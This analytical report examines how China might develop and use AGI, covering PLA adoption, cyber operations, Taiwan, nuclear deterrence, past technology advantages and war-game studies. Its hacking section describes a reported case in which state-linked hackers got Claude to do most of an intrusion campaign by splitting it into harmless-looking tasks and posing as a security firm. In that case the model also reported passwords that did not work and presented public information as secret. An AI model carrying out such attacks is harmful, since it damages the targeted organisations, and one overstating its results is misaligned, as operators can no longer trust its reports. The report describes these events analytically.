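Probasco and colleagues think the PLA may want AI partly because its leaders lack confidence in their officers. The PLA uses the phrase "five incapables" for officers who can't judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy troops or handle surprises. An AGI could do these kinds of mental tasks, but it's unclear whether the party would let one replace missing or distrusted commanders.

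Lim found the opposite view in *PLA Daily*. Between 2018 and 2025, the number of articles saying that a human commander must make the final decision rose from 45 to 153. The number mentioning AI rose from 967 to 2,513, so the share expressing this view rose from 4.7% to 6.1%. The usual reason given is that only a person can take responsibility for war. Keyword counts are a crude measure, and officers have an interest in saying that they can't be replaced. But *PLA Daily* is the official newspaper of the Central Military Commission, which has never withdrawn the principle.

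The party's desire for central control could make it either more or less willing to use AGI in the military. In the PLA, commanders share authority with political commissars and party committees, and a machine that acted alone would bypass all of them. Bresnick has argued that centralised decision-making may keep the PLA from making full use of AI advice, since officers who aren't free to act on the advice gain little from it. But an AGI that followed orders exactly could carry out Beijing's wishes without relying on generals it distrusts.

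AGI would most likely make command more centralised. Leaders would probably let machines act alone on tasks too fast for people, such as missile defence, jamming and the last minutes of a drone attack. They would use AGI to plan operations and watch their own officers, but would decide for themselves whether to start or widen a war. They have already agreed with the United States to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions.

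### Hacking and espionage

Cyber operations are the clearest sign of how quickly Chinese operators might adopt a more capable model. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that it had caught a group it linked to the Chinese state using its Claude model to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. The hackers split the attack into tasks that looked harmless and told Claude they worked for a legitimate security firm.

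Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, from exploring networks to sorting stolen data, while people stepped in at a few important points. Only a small number of the attempted break-ins succeeded. Claude also reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as secret.

Security researchers questioned the report because Anthropic had not published the technical traces others needed to check it. Some also doubted that the AI worked as independently as Anthropic claimed. Anthropic said it was highly confident that the Chinese state was behind the group, but outsiders couldn't verify this, and Beijing denies sponsoring such attacks. Anthropic also had an interest in the story, since it sells AI for cyber defence and supports tighter controls on chip exports to China.

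Even if the attribution to "the state" is correct, the hackers could have worked for the Ministry of State Security, the armed forces or a contractor. A 2024 leak from i-Soon, a private contractor, showed that it sold hacking services to Chinese police, intelligence and military customers.

If Anthropic identified the hackers correctly, Chinese state hackers used an American model even though its owner could watch them and cut them off. They would have much less reason to hesitate to use a Chinese model running on their own computers. The incident also suggests that individual hacking teams adopt AI without waiting for a national plan.

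The military tenders suggest the same, though Probasco and colleagues couldn't always tell whether the cyber products involved AI. One was for a platform that sets traps for intruders and traces attacks to their source. Another was for AI to test encryption methods, apparently including one that the Japanese government used until 2013. The PLA may therefore want to read old intercepted messages as well as new ones. An AGI would make archives of these messages more valuable, because it could read everything in them once someone had broken the encryption.

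Very little is public about how the Ministry of State Security itself uses AI. It doesn't publish thousands of tenders as the PLA does, so its plans could be ahead of the armed forces' or well behind them.

### Where AGI would go first

China's armed forces and intelligence services would probably use AGI first for intelligence analysis. The PLA has already issued tenders for software that translates Ukrainian and English, recognises foreign leaders' voices, reads think-tank reports and writes weekly summaries. An AGI could take over this work without new sensors or weapons, and analysts could check its conclusions before anyone acted on them. It would also find connections that analysts miss because they don't have time to read everything.

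Cyber operations would follow almost immediately. Hackers can test an attack on a copy of the target's software, so they would learn within hours whether the AGI's attacks worked. Its first task might well be defensive, because the minister of state security has warned that American models endanger Chinese infrastructure. To protect a power company, an AGI would search the company's software for flaws. Foreign companies often use the same software, so hackers could use the same flaws to break into networks abroad.

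An AGI that spread further than its operators intended could cause a crisis, and every attack might reveal a flaw that the victim could then fix. So China's leaders would probably approve wide use of AGI for spying but save the most destructive attacks for a war.

Military planners would use AGI to run war games and compare thousands of plans, but they would find it harder to know when to trust it. An invasion plan can look excellent in every simulation and still fail because the simulations all contain the same mistake. Such mistakes are more likely because the PLA lacks recent combat experience, and after the purges an officer might not dare to point one out.

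Weapons research would take longer but could matter most, as Rong and Hu suggested. An AGI could design better sensors, batteries or missiles, but engineers would still have to build and test them. China's large manufacturing industry would be a big advantage, though it still takes months or years to get from a good design to thousands of reliable weapons.

Logistics would need AGI less than other military work. The PLA already uses ordinary AI to manage warehouses, and researchers have proposed similar systems to predict aircraft fuel needs and equipment failures. With few chips to run an AGI, commanders would have little reason to use them for routine work such as tracking spare parts. They might instead have the AGI write better logistics software once, then run that software on cheap hardware.

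### What it would mean for Taiwan

China's plans for Taiwan don't depend on AGI. The Pentagon's annual report on Chinese military power, published on 23 December 2025, found that the PLA was still advancing towards its 2027 goals despite the purges (summarised in Erickson, 2026, *Latest Pentagon Report*). It also concluded that Beijing expects its forces to be able to win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027 (quoted in Deseret News, 2026).

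This judgement is about ability, not whether Xi would order an attack. The report's options are an invasion, missile and air strikes, and possibly a blockade, according to the text in Small Wars Journal. The report also describes a campaign of threats, legal pressure and large exercises to make Taiwan's government give in, as The Washington Times (2025) reported.

AGI would help most with this kind of pressure. China has already published the names and identification numbers of nearly 20 Taiwanese officers it accused of separatism. An AGI could write a personal message to every officer in Taiwan, using stolen data about debts, relatives and illnesses. It could also fake orders, cut power for an hour at a time and adjust the campaign each day to public reactions. Beijing could deny much of this and stop whenever it liked. But pressure can backfire, and people who know China has such a system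 might stop believing any alarming message.

AGI would help an invasion less at first. It could improve the plan, find more of the defenders' launchers and coordinate drones. But it couldn't produce landing ships or trained crews within months, and rough seas would still be an obstacle. The defenders might also have an AGI if China and the United States developed it at about the same time.

Even a large improvement in China's chances might not change the decision. Suppose that leaders consider only two outcomes, victory and defeat. An attack makes sense to them if:

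chance of victory > harm from defeat ÷ (harm from defeat + benefit of victory)

If defeat would hurt the leadership three times as much as victory would help it, attacking would be worthwhile only if the chance of victory exceeded 3 ÷ (3 + 1), or 75%. An AGI that raised the chance from 50% to 70% would be an enormous military advantage, but attacking would still be a bad choice. The real threshold would be higher, because even a successful war could kill many people and wreck trade, and because leaders could wait instead.

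A long lead in AGI would give China's leaders a good reason to delay a war over Taiwan, since their position would improve every year and Taiwan might eventually give in without one. A lead they expected to last only six months would be more dangerous, because they might see a chance that would not come again. A war would also endanger the AGI, because it could cut China off from foreign chips and from the computing power its labs rent abroad, and the data centres would become targets. Two professors at the PLA's Army Engineering University have warned that an enemy might attack computing centres and the power plants supplying them.

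The greatest danger may be that Xi misjudges his chances of winning a war. An AI system trained on inflated reports could give him a confident forecast of victory when few experienced generals are left to question it. Rong and Hu's warning about overconfidence applies here, though they were careful not to aim it at Xi.

### Nuclear deterrence

Nuclear weapons would limit what China could demand from the United States even if it had a long lead in AGI. Deterrence works because an attacker can't expect to destroy all of the other side's weapons. The American nuclear weapons that are hardest to find are on submarines, so the PLA's many requests for undersea detection could matter for deterrence, though most of them are probably meant for ordinary naval warfare.

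Suppose a country has ten missile submarines at sea, and an attacker has the same chance of destroying each one before it can fire. If the attempts are independent:

chance of destroying all of them = (chance of destroying one)¹⁰

If an attacker had a 90% chance of destroying each of ten submarines, it would destroy all ten only 35% of the time. Even with a 99% chance for each, at least one would survive about one time in ten, and a single submarine could destroy many cities. A sane leader would not accept those odds to gain Taiwan.

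The formula would be misleading if AGI found a weakness that all the submarines shared, such as a wake that could be detected by a new method or a flaw in the network that carries their orders. Success against one submarine would then make success against the rest much more likely. The attacker would still need enough sensors and weapons across the oceans to exploit a new detection method, and building them would take years. A network flaw could be quicker to exploit, but the attacker couldn't test it fully without risking discovery.

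Fear of such an ability could be dangerous long before either side had it. Rong and Hu noted that nobody can measure a rival's AGI accurately, so states will tend to overestimate it. China has far fewer nuclear weapons than the United States, so it would have more reason to worry if both countries reached AGI at the same time. It might respond by building more warheads, moving its missiles more often or preparing to launch as soon as it detected an attack. Launching that quickly would leave very little time to discover a false alarm.

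The speed of China's nuclear build-up may already depend on how threatened its leaders feel. The Pentagon's report found that warhead production had slowed. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that Beijing might see less danger from the United States than it did around 2021, though he also gave the aftermath of a corruption scandal in the missile force as a possible explanation. If Zhao's first explanation is right, an American AGI would probably lead China to speed up production again. If China had AGI and the United States had nothing equal to it, Beijing might build more slowly, and the United States would then have the stronger reason to expand its arsenal.

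## How China has used earlier technological advantages

China has had nuclear weapons for more than 60 years, so they are the longest-running example of how its leaders treat a powerful technology. China also leads the world in refining critical minerals and in making telecoms equipment, solar panels and electric cars. For part of 2021, it had Covid vaccines to spare when poorer countries had almost none. China was ahead in most of these cases, at least of the countries it was dealing with, but it has not been ahead in AI so far.

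### Nuclear weapons

China tested its first atomic bomb on 16 October 1964. On the same day the Government of the People's Republic of China (1964) promised never to be the first to use nuclear weapons and proposed a world summit on abolishing them. It said it had built the bomb to break the monopoly of the existing nuclear powers. It called the partial test ban that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had signed in 1963 a fraud meant to preserve that monopoly. Xi's warning against AI as a "solo performance" is a milder version of the same complaint. Beijing's objection to such agreements faded once it had a tested arsenal. In 1992 it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets only five countries, including China, have nuclear weapons.

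China initially gave up little by promising not to use nuclear weapons first, because the United States had tens of thousands of warheads and a Chinese first strike would have been suicidal. China's conduct towards weaker neighbours is better evidence of how it uses a nuclear advantage. In 1979 it invaded Vietnam, which had no nuclear weapons, and withdrew after a month of heavy losses without threatening to use its own. Vietnam's alliance with the Soviet Union gave Beijing another reason to be careful.

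For decades China also built far fewer nuclear weapons than it could have. For more than 30 years it accepted that a first strike might destroy its arsenal. To explain this, Fravel and Medeiros, in *China's Search for Assured Retaliation*, point to political obstacles to new military doctrine and to leaders' belief that a few surviving weapons were enough to deter an attack. Shortage of money explains little after the early 1980s. In 2020, 56 years after China's first nuclear test, the Pentagon still estimated its stockpile to be in the low 200s.

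China's nuclear arsenal then tripled. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, estimate that China has about 620 warheads and count some 350 new missile silos, most of them in three desert fields where construction began in 2020. Those warheads are about a twentieth of the world total, which Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimate at 12,187. Even the Pentagon's highest projection for China, 1,500 warheads by 2035, is less than half the current American stockpile.

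Analysts disagree about what caused the change. *Raising the minimum*, from Defense Priorities, a think tank that favours a restrained American foreign policy, points to American missile defences and smaller battlefield nuclear weapons. But Chinese specialists had worried about American defences for years before the silos appeared, so those defences can't fully explain the timing. If leaders' beliefs had kept the arsenal small, a change in those beliefs under Xi probably contributed.

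Foreign forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated the growth of China's nuclear arsenal. In 1984 the US Defense Intelligence Agency projected that China could have more than 800 warheads by 1994, several times the actual number. Cunningham and Fravel reviewed Chinese military writings in *Assuring Assured Retaliation* (2015) and expected only a modest expansion, but large silo fields appeared five years later. They were right that China would keep its official strategy. China repeated its no-first-use pledge in late 2025, and Kristensen and colleagues think it stores nearly all its warheads apart from their launchers. The pledge restricts how China may use its nuclear weapons but does not limit their number. Beijing also promises to keep only the "minimum" its security requires, but has never said how many weapons that is.

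China did share nuclear weapons technology in one important case. The encyclopaedia entry *Nuclear weapons of China* calls Chinese aid "instrumental" to Pakistan's bomb. Pakistan was a close partner of China and an enemy of India, which had fought a border war with China in 1962. China opposed a nuclear monopoly in principle but did not share the technology with everyone, though it was willing to help a friendly country that would divert a rival's attention.

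### Critical minerals

Rare earths are 17 metals that go into magnets for cars, wind turbines and missiles. China has dominated the supply since the 1990s, when its low prices helped drive foreign mines out of business. It refines more than 90% of the world's rare earths, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). Exame's *China dá mais dois meses de trégua aos EUA* (2026) gives about 70%, which is closer to the usual estimate of China's share of mining.

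For most of this period China sold rare earths to anyone, though it limited exports with quotas. In 2010 shipments to Japan stalled for about two months after Japan arrested a Chinese fishing captain near disputed islands. Beijing denied ordering an embargo, and scholars still argue about whether it did. China dropped the quotas in 2015 after losing a case at the World Trade Organization.

The pressure has been much more open since late 2024. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) and Global Rift describe the main steps:

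- In December 2024, China tightened controls on exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which chipmakers and arms manufacturers need. Analysts widely saw this as retaliation for new American chip controls.
- In April 2025, after President Trump announced worldwide tariffs, it began to require licences for seven rare earths.
- In October 2025, it added five more and, for the first time, claimed control over goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths.
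- In November 2025, after Xi and Trump met in South Korea, it suspended the October rules and the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for about a year.
- In November 2026, it extended these suspensions by two months, to 10 January 2027 for the rare earths and 27 January for the other minerals.

Exame reports that Washington agreed to hold back some tariffs, including an extra 100% tariff on Chinese goods, in return for China's original suspension. Beijing also kept part of its leverage. The licences of April 2025 and a ban on exports to American military users are still in force, as Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund told VOA.

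The November extensions came during the quarrel over Washington's new limits on renting chips abroad. An economist quoted in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* warned that bringing back the rare-earth controls would destroy the truce. Beijing evidently preferred to keep the threat for later, and a two-month deadline lets it remind Washington regularly.

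Using this kind of leverage weakens it. After 2010 Japan invested in an Australian mining company and built up stockpiles, and over the following decade or so its dependence on Chinese rare earths fell from about 90% to about 60%. If China had the only AGI and cut off a customer, every other customer would have a reason to build or buy an alternative. How much that worried Beijing would depend on how long the alternative took, and a rival lab might be only months behind, whereas new mines and refineries take years.

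### Networks, solar panels and electric cars

In its big export industries, China has mostly tried to sell as much as possible. Huawei became the largest maker of telecoms equipment in the early 2010s by offering good products at low prices, and Chinese state banks often lent its customers the money to buy them. American sanctions in 2019 and 2020 cut Huawei off from the best chips, and many rich countries excluded it from their 5G networks, but it kept much of its business in poorer countries.

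Western governments feared that Beijing could use Huawei's equipment to spy or to switch off networks. The French newspaper *Le Monde* reported in 2018 that computers at the African Union's headquarters, which China had built, had sent data to Shanghai every night for five years. China and Huawei denied any spying. Beijing is not publicly known to have shut down another country's network, but it has put pressure on countries that refused to buy Huawei's equipment. After Sweden banned Huawei from its 5G networks in 2020, the Swedish company Ericsson lost most of its share of new 5G contracts in China.

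Chinese local governments offered solar panel makers cheap land and loans, dozens of companies built factories, and prices fell by roughly 90% in the 2010s. China now has more than 80% of the world's capacity at every main stage of solar panel production, according to the International Energy Agency. The agency also found that China made over 70% of the world's electric cars in 2024, after state support that the American think tank CSIS put at about $231 billion between 2009 and 2023. Both industries supplied the world with cheap clean technology and caused heavy losses for foreign competitors. The United States and the European Union responded with tariffs.

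China has been much less willing to share the knowledge behind these products. Chinese companies that had once learned from foreign partners in joint ventures now had secrets of their own, and officials began to protect those secrets. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that the commerce ministry had advised carmakers to keep their most advanced technology at home and send kits of parts to their foreign factories. In July 2025 the ministry began requiring export licences for some methods of making battery materials. The October 2026 draft on AI exports also covers solar technology.

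### Covid vaccines

Vaccines are the only case here where China's advantage came suddenly. In May 2020 Xi promised that a Chinese vaccine would be a "global public good". A month later the armed forces got permission to use one that military scientists had helped to develop. No vaccine was approved for the general public until six months after that.

In early 2021 the United States kept nearly all its Covid-19 vaccine doses for Americans, while China exported large numbers. By the end of that year China had shipped well over a billion doses, and it sold most of them rather than donating them. Chinese companies also let partners in countries such as Brazil and Indonesia complete the last stages of production.

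Some governments said Chinese vaccines came with conditions. The Associated Press reported in June 2021 that Ukraine had withdrawn from an international statement on Xinjiang after China threatened to withhold at least 500,000 doses. Paraguay, which recognises Taiwan, said people offering Chinese vaccines had asked it to break off relations with Taiwan. Beijing denied involvement.

The advantage lasted less than a year. Western supplies grew, and the American and German mRNA vaccines gave better protection, so demand for Chinese vaccines collapsed. Even then, Beijing never approved a foreign mRNA vaccine for general use among its citizens on the mainland, accepting worse protection for them rather than dependence on a foreign product.

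In early 2021, China's Covid-19 vaccine policy was more generous to foreigners than America's. But China had almost no infections at home, so it gave up little by sending doses abroad. It would give up more by sharing an AGI, because foreign users would take up scarce chips.

### Does China want to replace the United States?

China usually sold what it had. The exceptions mostly followed American restrictions on trade or technology, or concerned subjects on which Beijing rarely compromises, such as Taiwan, Xinjiang and disputed islands. This matters for AGI because a much stronger China might refuse to compromise on more subjects. Scholars disagree about whether it would, because they disagree about what China wants.

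Doshi (2021), in *The long game*, makes the best-known case for large ambitions. Rush Doshi, who later worked on China policy in President Biden's White House, built a database of party documents, officials' memoirs and records of their daily work. He argues that China has followed three strategies for displacing the United States:

- From 1989 to 2008, it quietly weakened American power over China.
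- From 2008 to 2016, it built up its own power in Asia.
- Since then, it has been trying to do both worldwide.

In *Great Changes Unseen in a Century*, Doshi (2021) argues that each change in China's strategy followed a shift in how Chinese leaders saw American power. The collapse of the Soviet Union made the United States look more dangerous, and the 2008 financial crisis made it look weaker. He links the latest change to Brexit and Trump's election, after which Xi began to use the phrase in Doshi's title.

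If Doshi is right, an AGI lead would be dangerous partly because Chinese leaders would see it as the largest relative fall in American power in living memory, and would probably adopt a bolder strategy within a year or two. AGI could also help them with everything he thinks a leading power needs, since they could use it to threaten, reward and impress other countries.

Doshi's evidence is strongest on how confident China's leaders feel. He admits that Xi's language about American decline is often indirect. The clearest statements that China will overtake the United States come from academics and state media. A country can also expect to become the strongest without planning to displace another.

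Kang, Wong and Chan (2025) reach the opposite conclusion in *What Does China Want?* They used computer-assisted text analysis on about 12,000 articles, mainly from *People's Daily*, and hundreds of Xi's speeches. They also studied how officials used three phrases: "struggle", "rise of the East, decline of the West" and "no intention to replace the United States". They conclude that China is mainly concerned with its borders, its sovereignty, its foreign trade and the party's survival. They expect China's aims to stay limited as its power grows, because most of these concerns date back to the nineteenth century. On this view, Beijing would use AGI to pursue its existing aims, above all in Taiwan.

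Critics replied in the same journal. Gruffydd-Jones (2026), in *Correspondence*, objected that the texts show "what China says it wants", which may not be what it actually wants. Andrea Ghiselli and Todd Hall, in *Correspondence* (Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues, 2026), pointed out that Beijing usually attacks the United States through euphemisms, so a search for the country's name misses much of the hostility.

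*What Does China Want?*, a defence of the article in the Beijing-based newsletter Pekingnology, argues that these peaceful aims are more than empty rhetoric. It says the party teaches them to schoolchildren and its own members, which makes them harder to contradict later. This argument has some merit, but the party has survived sharp reversals, such as its sudden retreat from strict Covid controls in 2022.

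The reader comments below that newsletter include a better objection. Few rising powers have announced that they wanted to dominate others, so China's official texts would look much the same whether or not it wanted dominance. Like Xi's Shanghai speech, these texts are weak evidence of China's intentions, and so are many of the phrases Doshi relies on.

China's conduct is more informative. In 2010 it may have used rare earths against one neighbour over one incident, though it denied doing so. In 2025 it openly claimed control over products made anywhere in the world. A letter in the 2026 correspondence makes the general point that Beijing takes more risks as its abilities grow, even if its goals haven't changed. But its 2025 demands were fairly modest, mainly relief from American tariffs and technology controls. So far, the evidence seems to support Kang and colleagues on China's aims and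 their critics on its methods.

It is less certain that those aims would stay limited with AGI, because China has never had the chance to pursue much larger ones. Da Wei, a foreign policy scholar at Tsinghua University, has said that China has neither the ability nor a strong wish to take over America's role in the world, according to *What Does China Want?*, a podcast on the article (Kuo, 2025). AGI could give China that ability, which might in turn strengthen the wish.

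### Inventing a technology and spreading it

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, examines general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, that can improve almost every industry. He argues that the countries that gained most from them were those that spread them most widely, regardless of who invented them. He therefore doubts that being first matters as much as either side in this debate might assume.

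In the late nineteenth century, Germany had the best chemical industry. The United States pulled ahead because it trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers, who brought machine tools and standard parts to factories of every kind. In the 1980s, many Americans feared that Japan's lead in memory chips and consumer electronics would make it the top economic power. American companies then used computers across much more of their economy than Japanese companies did, and Japan fell behind.

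Simple arithmetic shows why spread can matter more than quality:

gain to the economy ≈ share of the economy using the technology × improvement where it is used

If one country's AI makes work 50% more productive but only 20% of its economy uses it, its overall productivity rises 10%. A country whose weaker AI makes work 30% more productive across 60% of its economy gains 18%.

The AI+ programme looks like an attempt to follow this advice, but Ding is doubtful about China's chances. In earlier work he found that China scores far better on measures of innovation than on measures of diffusion, because its best companies and universities are excellent while ordinary firms are slow to adopt technologies like cloud computing. Electric cars are a counterexample, since they and plug-in hybrids made up about half of new cars sold in China in 2025. But a driver can switch to an electric car quickly,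 while a factory that adopts AI may have to reorganise its records, staff and machines.

AGI might not follow the historical pattern Ding describes. General-purpose technologies spread slowly mainly because people have to learn how to use them, and an AGI could do much of that work itself. It could study a factory, write the software and train the staff. Managers who hide data or fear for their jobs would still slow adoption, as would a shortage of chips. Ding's theory is also about economic strength over decades. It is much less reassuring about a six-month military or hacking advantage, because a government could use that with a few thousand skilled people and no change in the wider economy.

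### How far the comparison holds

AGI differs from all these technologies in important ways. It could help build its successor, which a solar panel can't do. Anyone with an AGI's weights can copy it for free, whereas the buyer of a rare-earth magnet can't duplicate it that way. AGI could also help run hospitals and factories. Nuclear weapons have no such uses, so China never had to weigh their military value against the profits from selling them.

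The largest difference is that China has rarely been first. Americans made the first practical solar cells, and foreign companies pioneered mobile phones and lithium-ion batteries. China gained its advantage by making these things cheaply and in huge numbers, over ten or twenty years, in full view of its competitors. This record helps a lot in predicting how China would behave if China and a rival country both had AGI and were competing for customers, but it helps little in predicting what the Chinese government would do if it suddenly had something no one else could make.

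Other cases could also give a different impression. High-speed rail or shipbuilding would make China look more like an ordinary exporter, and its dams on the upper Mekong would make it look more secretive. Civilian drones are a useful check because their history is neither especially flattering nor damning. The Chinese company DJI sold them to almost anyone for a decade and came to dominate the market. Beijing began to restrict exports of some models and parts in 2023, after both sides in Ukraine had shown how useful cheap drones were in war. That matches the other cases fairly well, though one more hand-picked example doesn't prove much.

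China has sold batteries, cars and solar panels abroad while protecting the methods used to make them, and this is the most reliable lesson from its earlier technological advantages. It would have stronger reasons to do the same with AGI, because the method would be worth more and easier to steal. The draft rules on AI exports already follow much the same pattern.

Beijing would probably also use access to its AGI as a bargaining tool, especially if Washington restricted something that China needed. China's record on mineral exports suggests that it would negotiate over access, suspend restrictions for a few months at a time and keep the strictest ones for military users. Cutting off a country without provocation would be less typical, though a country in a dispute with China over Taiwan would have good reason to worry.

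China's nuclear record suggests that it would be more likely to keep a promise about AGI that restricted a particular use than one that called for general restraint. Its no-first-use pledge has lasted 62 years, partly because China rarely had anything to gain by breaking it, while its promise of a "minimum" arsenal did not stop the number of warheads from tripling. Beijing might therefore keep its 2024 promise to keep nuclear weapons under human control and still run as many copies of an AGI as its chips allowed.

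## Scenarios, war games and models of a race

China's record with older technologies is little guide to the most extreme cases, in which one country has AGI and the other fears it will never catch up. Researchers have explored these cases with written scenarios, role-playing games and mathematical models. These exercises are useful for seeing how one decision might lead to another under pressure, but much less so for learning what Chinese leaders want, because the designers and players have to guess it, and hardly any of them seem to have been Chinese.

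### A single national project

The best-known scenario is AI 2027, which former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues published in April 2025. It is a story about the following few years, in which an American company called OpenBrain competes with a Chinese one called DeepCent.

In the story, China falls behind in 2026 because it lacks compute. The government sends every new AI chip it can make or smuggle from Taiwan to one site, the Centralized Development Zone, which holds millions of chips. That is 10% of the world's AI computing power, about as much as a single leading American lab has. In 2027 OpenBrain's AI takes over most of the company's research. China can't keep up with the new methods, so it steals the model's weights.

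Kokotajlo and his colleagues were right that compute would be China's main weakness and that labs would use AI to speed up their own research. So far they have been wrong about Beijing's response. In late 2026 the leading Chinese labs were still training separate models and competing for customers, and officials had sometimes kept Nvidia's chips out of the country to help Chinese chipmakers. Training compute also grows faster in AI 2027 than it has in reality. Before the scenario's race becomes intense, OpenBrain has already trained a public model with 10²⁷ operations, about 50 times as many as the largest Chinese training runs had used by October 2026.

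The scenario's theft of model weights is set in 2027, so it is too early to check. American labs have so far accused Chinese ones of distillation, which copies only a model's answers. Stolen weights would be far more useful because China could run the whole system. They could give China AGI within months of the United States, even if its own research was years behind. But the thieves wouldn't get the chips to run many copies, or the people who built the model. China would soon fall behind again unless the stolen AGI could do the research for the next one.

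### How the games portray China

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game that researchers at Cambridge and Oxford developed from 2018. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Players form four teams, usually the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies such as Microsoft and Tencent. Each turn, a team takes up to two policy actions of any kind and divides its research effort among technologies that lead towards AGI. Teams can keep their moves secret. An organiser then decides what happens, though dice rolls often determine whether the final AI is safe.

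Several patterns came up repeatedly:

- The Chinese government and the Chinese company acted almost as one team. Their players spent most turns at the same table, although nobody had told them to.
- Theft of model weights or research secrets was one of the commonest moves.
- In "quite a few" games, the side in second place attacked the leader, often by hacking, to stop it from finishing.
- More than one team often reached the most advanced AI on the final turn, so nobody had a monopoly.
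- Players often made agreements too late and then broke them.

The Chinese side was more likely to use force when two American companies were racing each other and neglecting safety. Its players could attack out of fear of an accident or of American power, even if China did not want dominance.

None of this can be turned into a probability. Gruetzemacher and colleagues don't say how many games "quite a few" was, and they had written records of only 17. The three organisers designed the game, judged the moves and drew the lessons. Twenty-one games took place in Britain, seven in the United States, eight online and seven in Belgium, Sweden, France and Singapore. None took place in China, so the close partnership between Beijing and Tencent may mainly show what Western players think China is like. Real Chinese labs objected when the commerce ministry discussed strict export controls in summer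 2026, and the ministry's draft was milder. The partnership might become realistic with AGI at stake, though, because founders would have strong reasons to go to the leadership early.

The organisers unexpectedly became more willing to accept that China might win the race, provided an agreement protected the independence of Western countries. They also came to think that any good outcome would require guarantees for both democratic and non-democratic governments. A Chinese leadership that cares most about staying in power might find such a guarantee attractive, but it would have to believe that an American government with AGI would respect it.

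The American think tank RAND has run the largest series of games about AGI. Girven, who works on them, counted 52 runs of nine crisis scenarios and more than 1,400 hours of play. Each run lasted two hours, so each had about 13 players on average. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI now puts the total in the hundreds on its web page.

In these games, China is usually part of the problem players have to solve. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario called "Two Moonshots". In the scenario, American spies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. A leading American company then claims to have reached AGI and asks Washington for help, and the players advise the president.

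The designers made China's decision before the game began, so the results can't show whether China would make it. The imaginary programme is about 25 times the size of the national AI fund that China set up in January 2025. The players' choices still matter for China, because Beijing would have to react to them. Players who worried most about falling behind wanted to hinder China or speed up American work, while those who worried more about the technology itself wanted an understanding with Beijing, even if the United States lost some of its lead. Their choices depended heavily on whether they thought the first country to reach AGI would stay ahead.

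Other RAND games have the same American viewpoint. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, ran "Robot Insurgency" four times, simulating a meeting of the president's national security team. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential*, ran ten exercises with 119 people about a virus designed with AI and released by accident. These are sensible ways to prepare American officials. We would learn more about China from a game in which retired Chinese officials played their own government, though they might behave better in front of foreigners than in Beijing.

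RAND has also written eight scenarios of how AGI could change world politics. According to its newsletter *How AI Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025), in "Cold War 2" many different groups develop AGI, which strengthens America's rivals, especially China. In "The New '90s", development is centralised and the United States pulls ahead. On this view, open weights help China as long as it is behind.

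### Sabotage between rivals

In the games, players in second place often tried to sabotage the leader. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, built a strategy on this idea with the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they argued that any great power would act to stop a rival from gaining sole control of superintelligence. They warned that an American "Manhattan Project" for AGI could provoke fierce retaliation from China, possibly a cyberattack, according to Slashdot's *Eric Schmidt Argues Against a 'Manhattan Project for AGI'*. They hoped the threat of sabotage would deter both countries from seeking such control, much as the threat of retaliation deters nuclear war.

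To sabotage an American project, China's leaders would need to know how close it was to AGI, believe that the American lead would last, have a way to stop the project and accept the risk of retaliation. At the moment they don't seem to expect a lasting lead, since Chinese plans treat AI mainly as a tool for the economy. But an American AGI could quickly change their minds, and the minister of state security already describes American models as a danger to Chinese infrastructure.

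In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026), the philosophers and political scientists Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung doubt that the United States or China would start a war to stop the other from building superintelligence. They think leaders would probably dismiss the threat as science fiction until very late, that bombing a nuclear power's data centres would be extremely dangerous, and that cyberattacks might not work. But they don't rule war out. The United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and they think a government might take a similar risk if it could see that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself.

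China would probably try theft before sabotage. Sabotage might delay an American lab by only a few weeks, because the lab would have backups, while theft could give China the same system. American agencies said in 2024 that Chinese state hackers had hidden in US energy, water and transport networks, so China appears to have practice in getting access long before it needs it. Victims can't easily tell what an intruder wants, so if Chinese hackers broke into an American lab to copy an AGI, the US government might mistake the theft for sabotage and respond accordingly.

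If China were ahead, it would have to worry about American sabotage, which would be a strong reason for secrecy. It would also be a reason not to put all the country's chips in one place, as China does in AI 2027, because a single huge site would be easy to find and attack. Spreading the chips across several sites would be safer but slower, so the leadership would have to choose between speed and security.

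Taiwan makes the problem worse because its factories produce a large share of the world's advanced chips. A blockade of the island would also hurt American labs, which would give Chinese leaders who feared an American AGI another reason to order it. But a blockade would be a poor way to stop a nearly finished project, because American data centres would keep the chips they already had. In Intelligence Rising, chip supply interruptions slowed AI development but never stopped it.

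### When a government would sprint

A small model helps to show what would make Chinese leaders sprint towards AGI or superintelligence, which here means putting speed ahead of safety. The numbers below are purely illustrative. A government sprints if:

chance of a lasting lead × value of that lead > added risk of disaster × cost of the disaster

Suppose leaders value a lasting lead at 100 and a disaster at −500, and sprinting raises the risk of disaster by 5 percentage points. The expected harm from sprinting is then 5% × 500, or 25. If leaders think sprinting raises the chance of a lasting lead by 10 percentage points, the expected gain is 10, so they hold back. If they think it raises the chance by 50 points, the expected gain is 50, so they sprint. The break-even point is 25 points.

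Two governments that fear disaster equally can therefore behave very differently if only one believes a lead would last. Chinese officials who think of AI as something like electricity would be close to the 10% case. American officials who expect AI to design better AI, and the leader to pull further ahead each month, would be closer to the 50% case.

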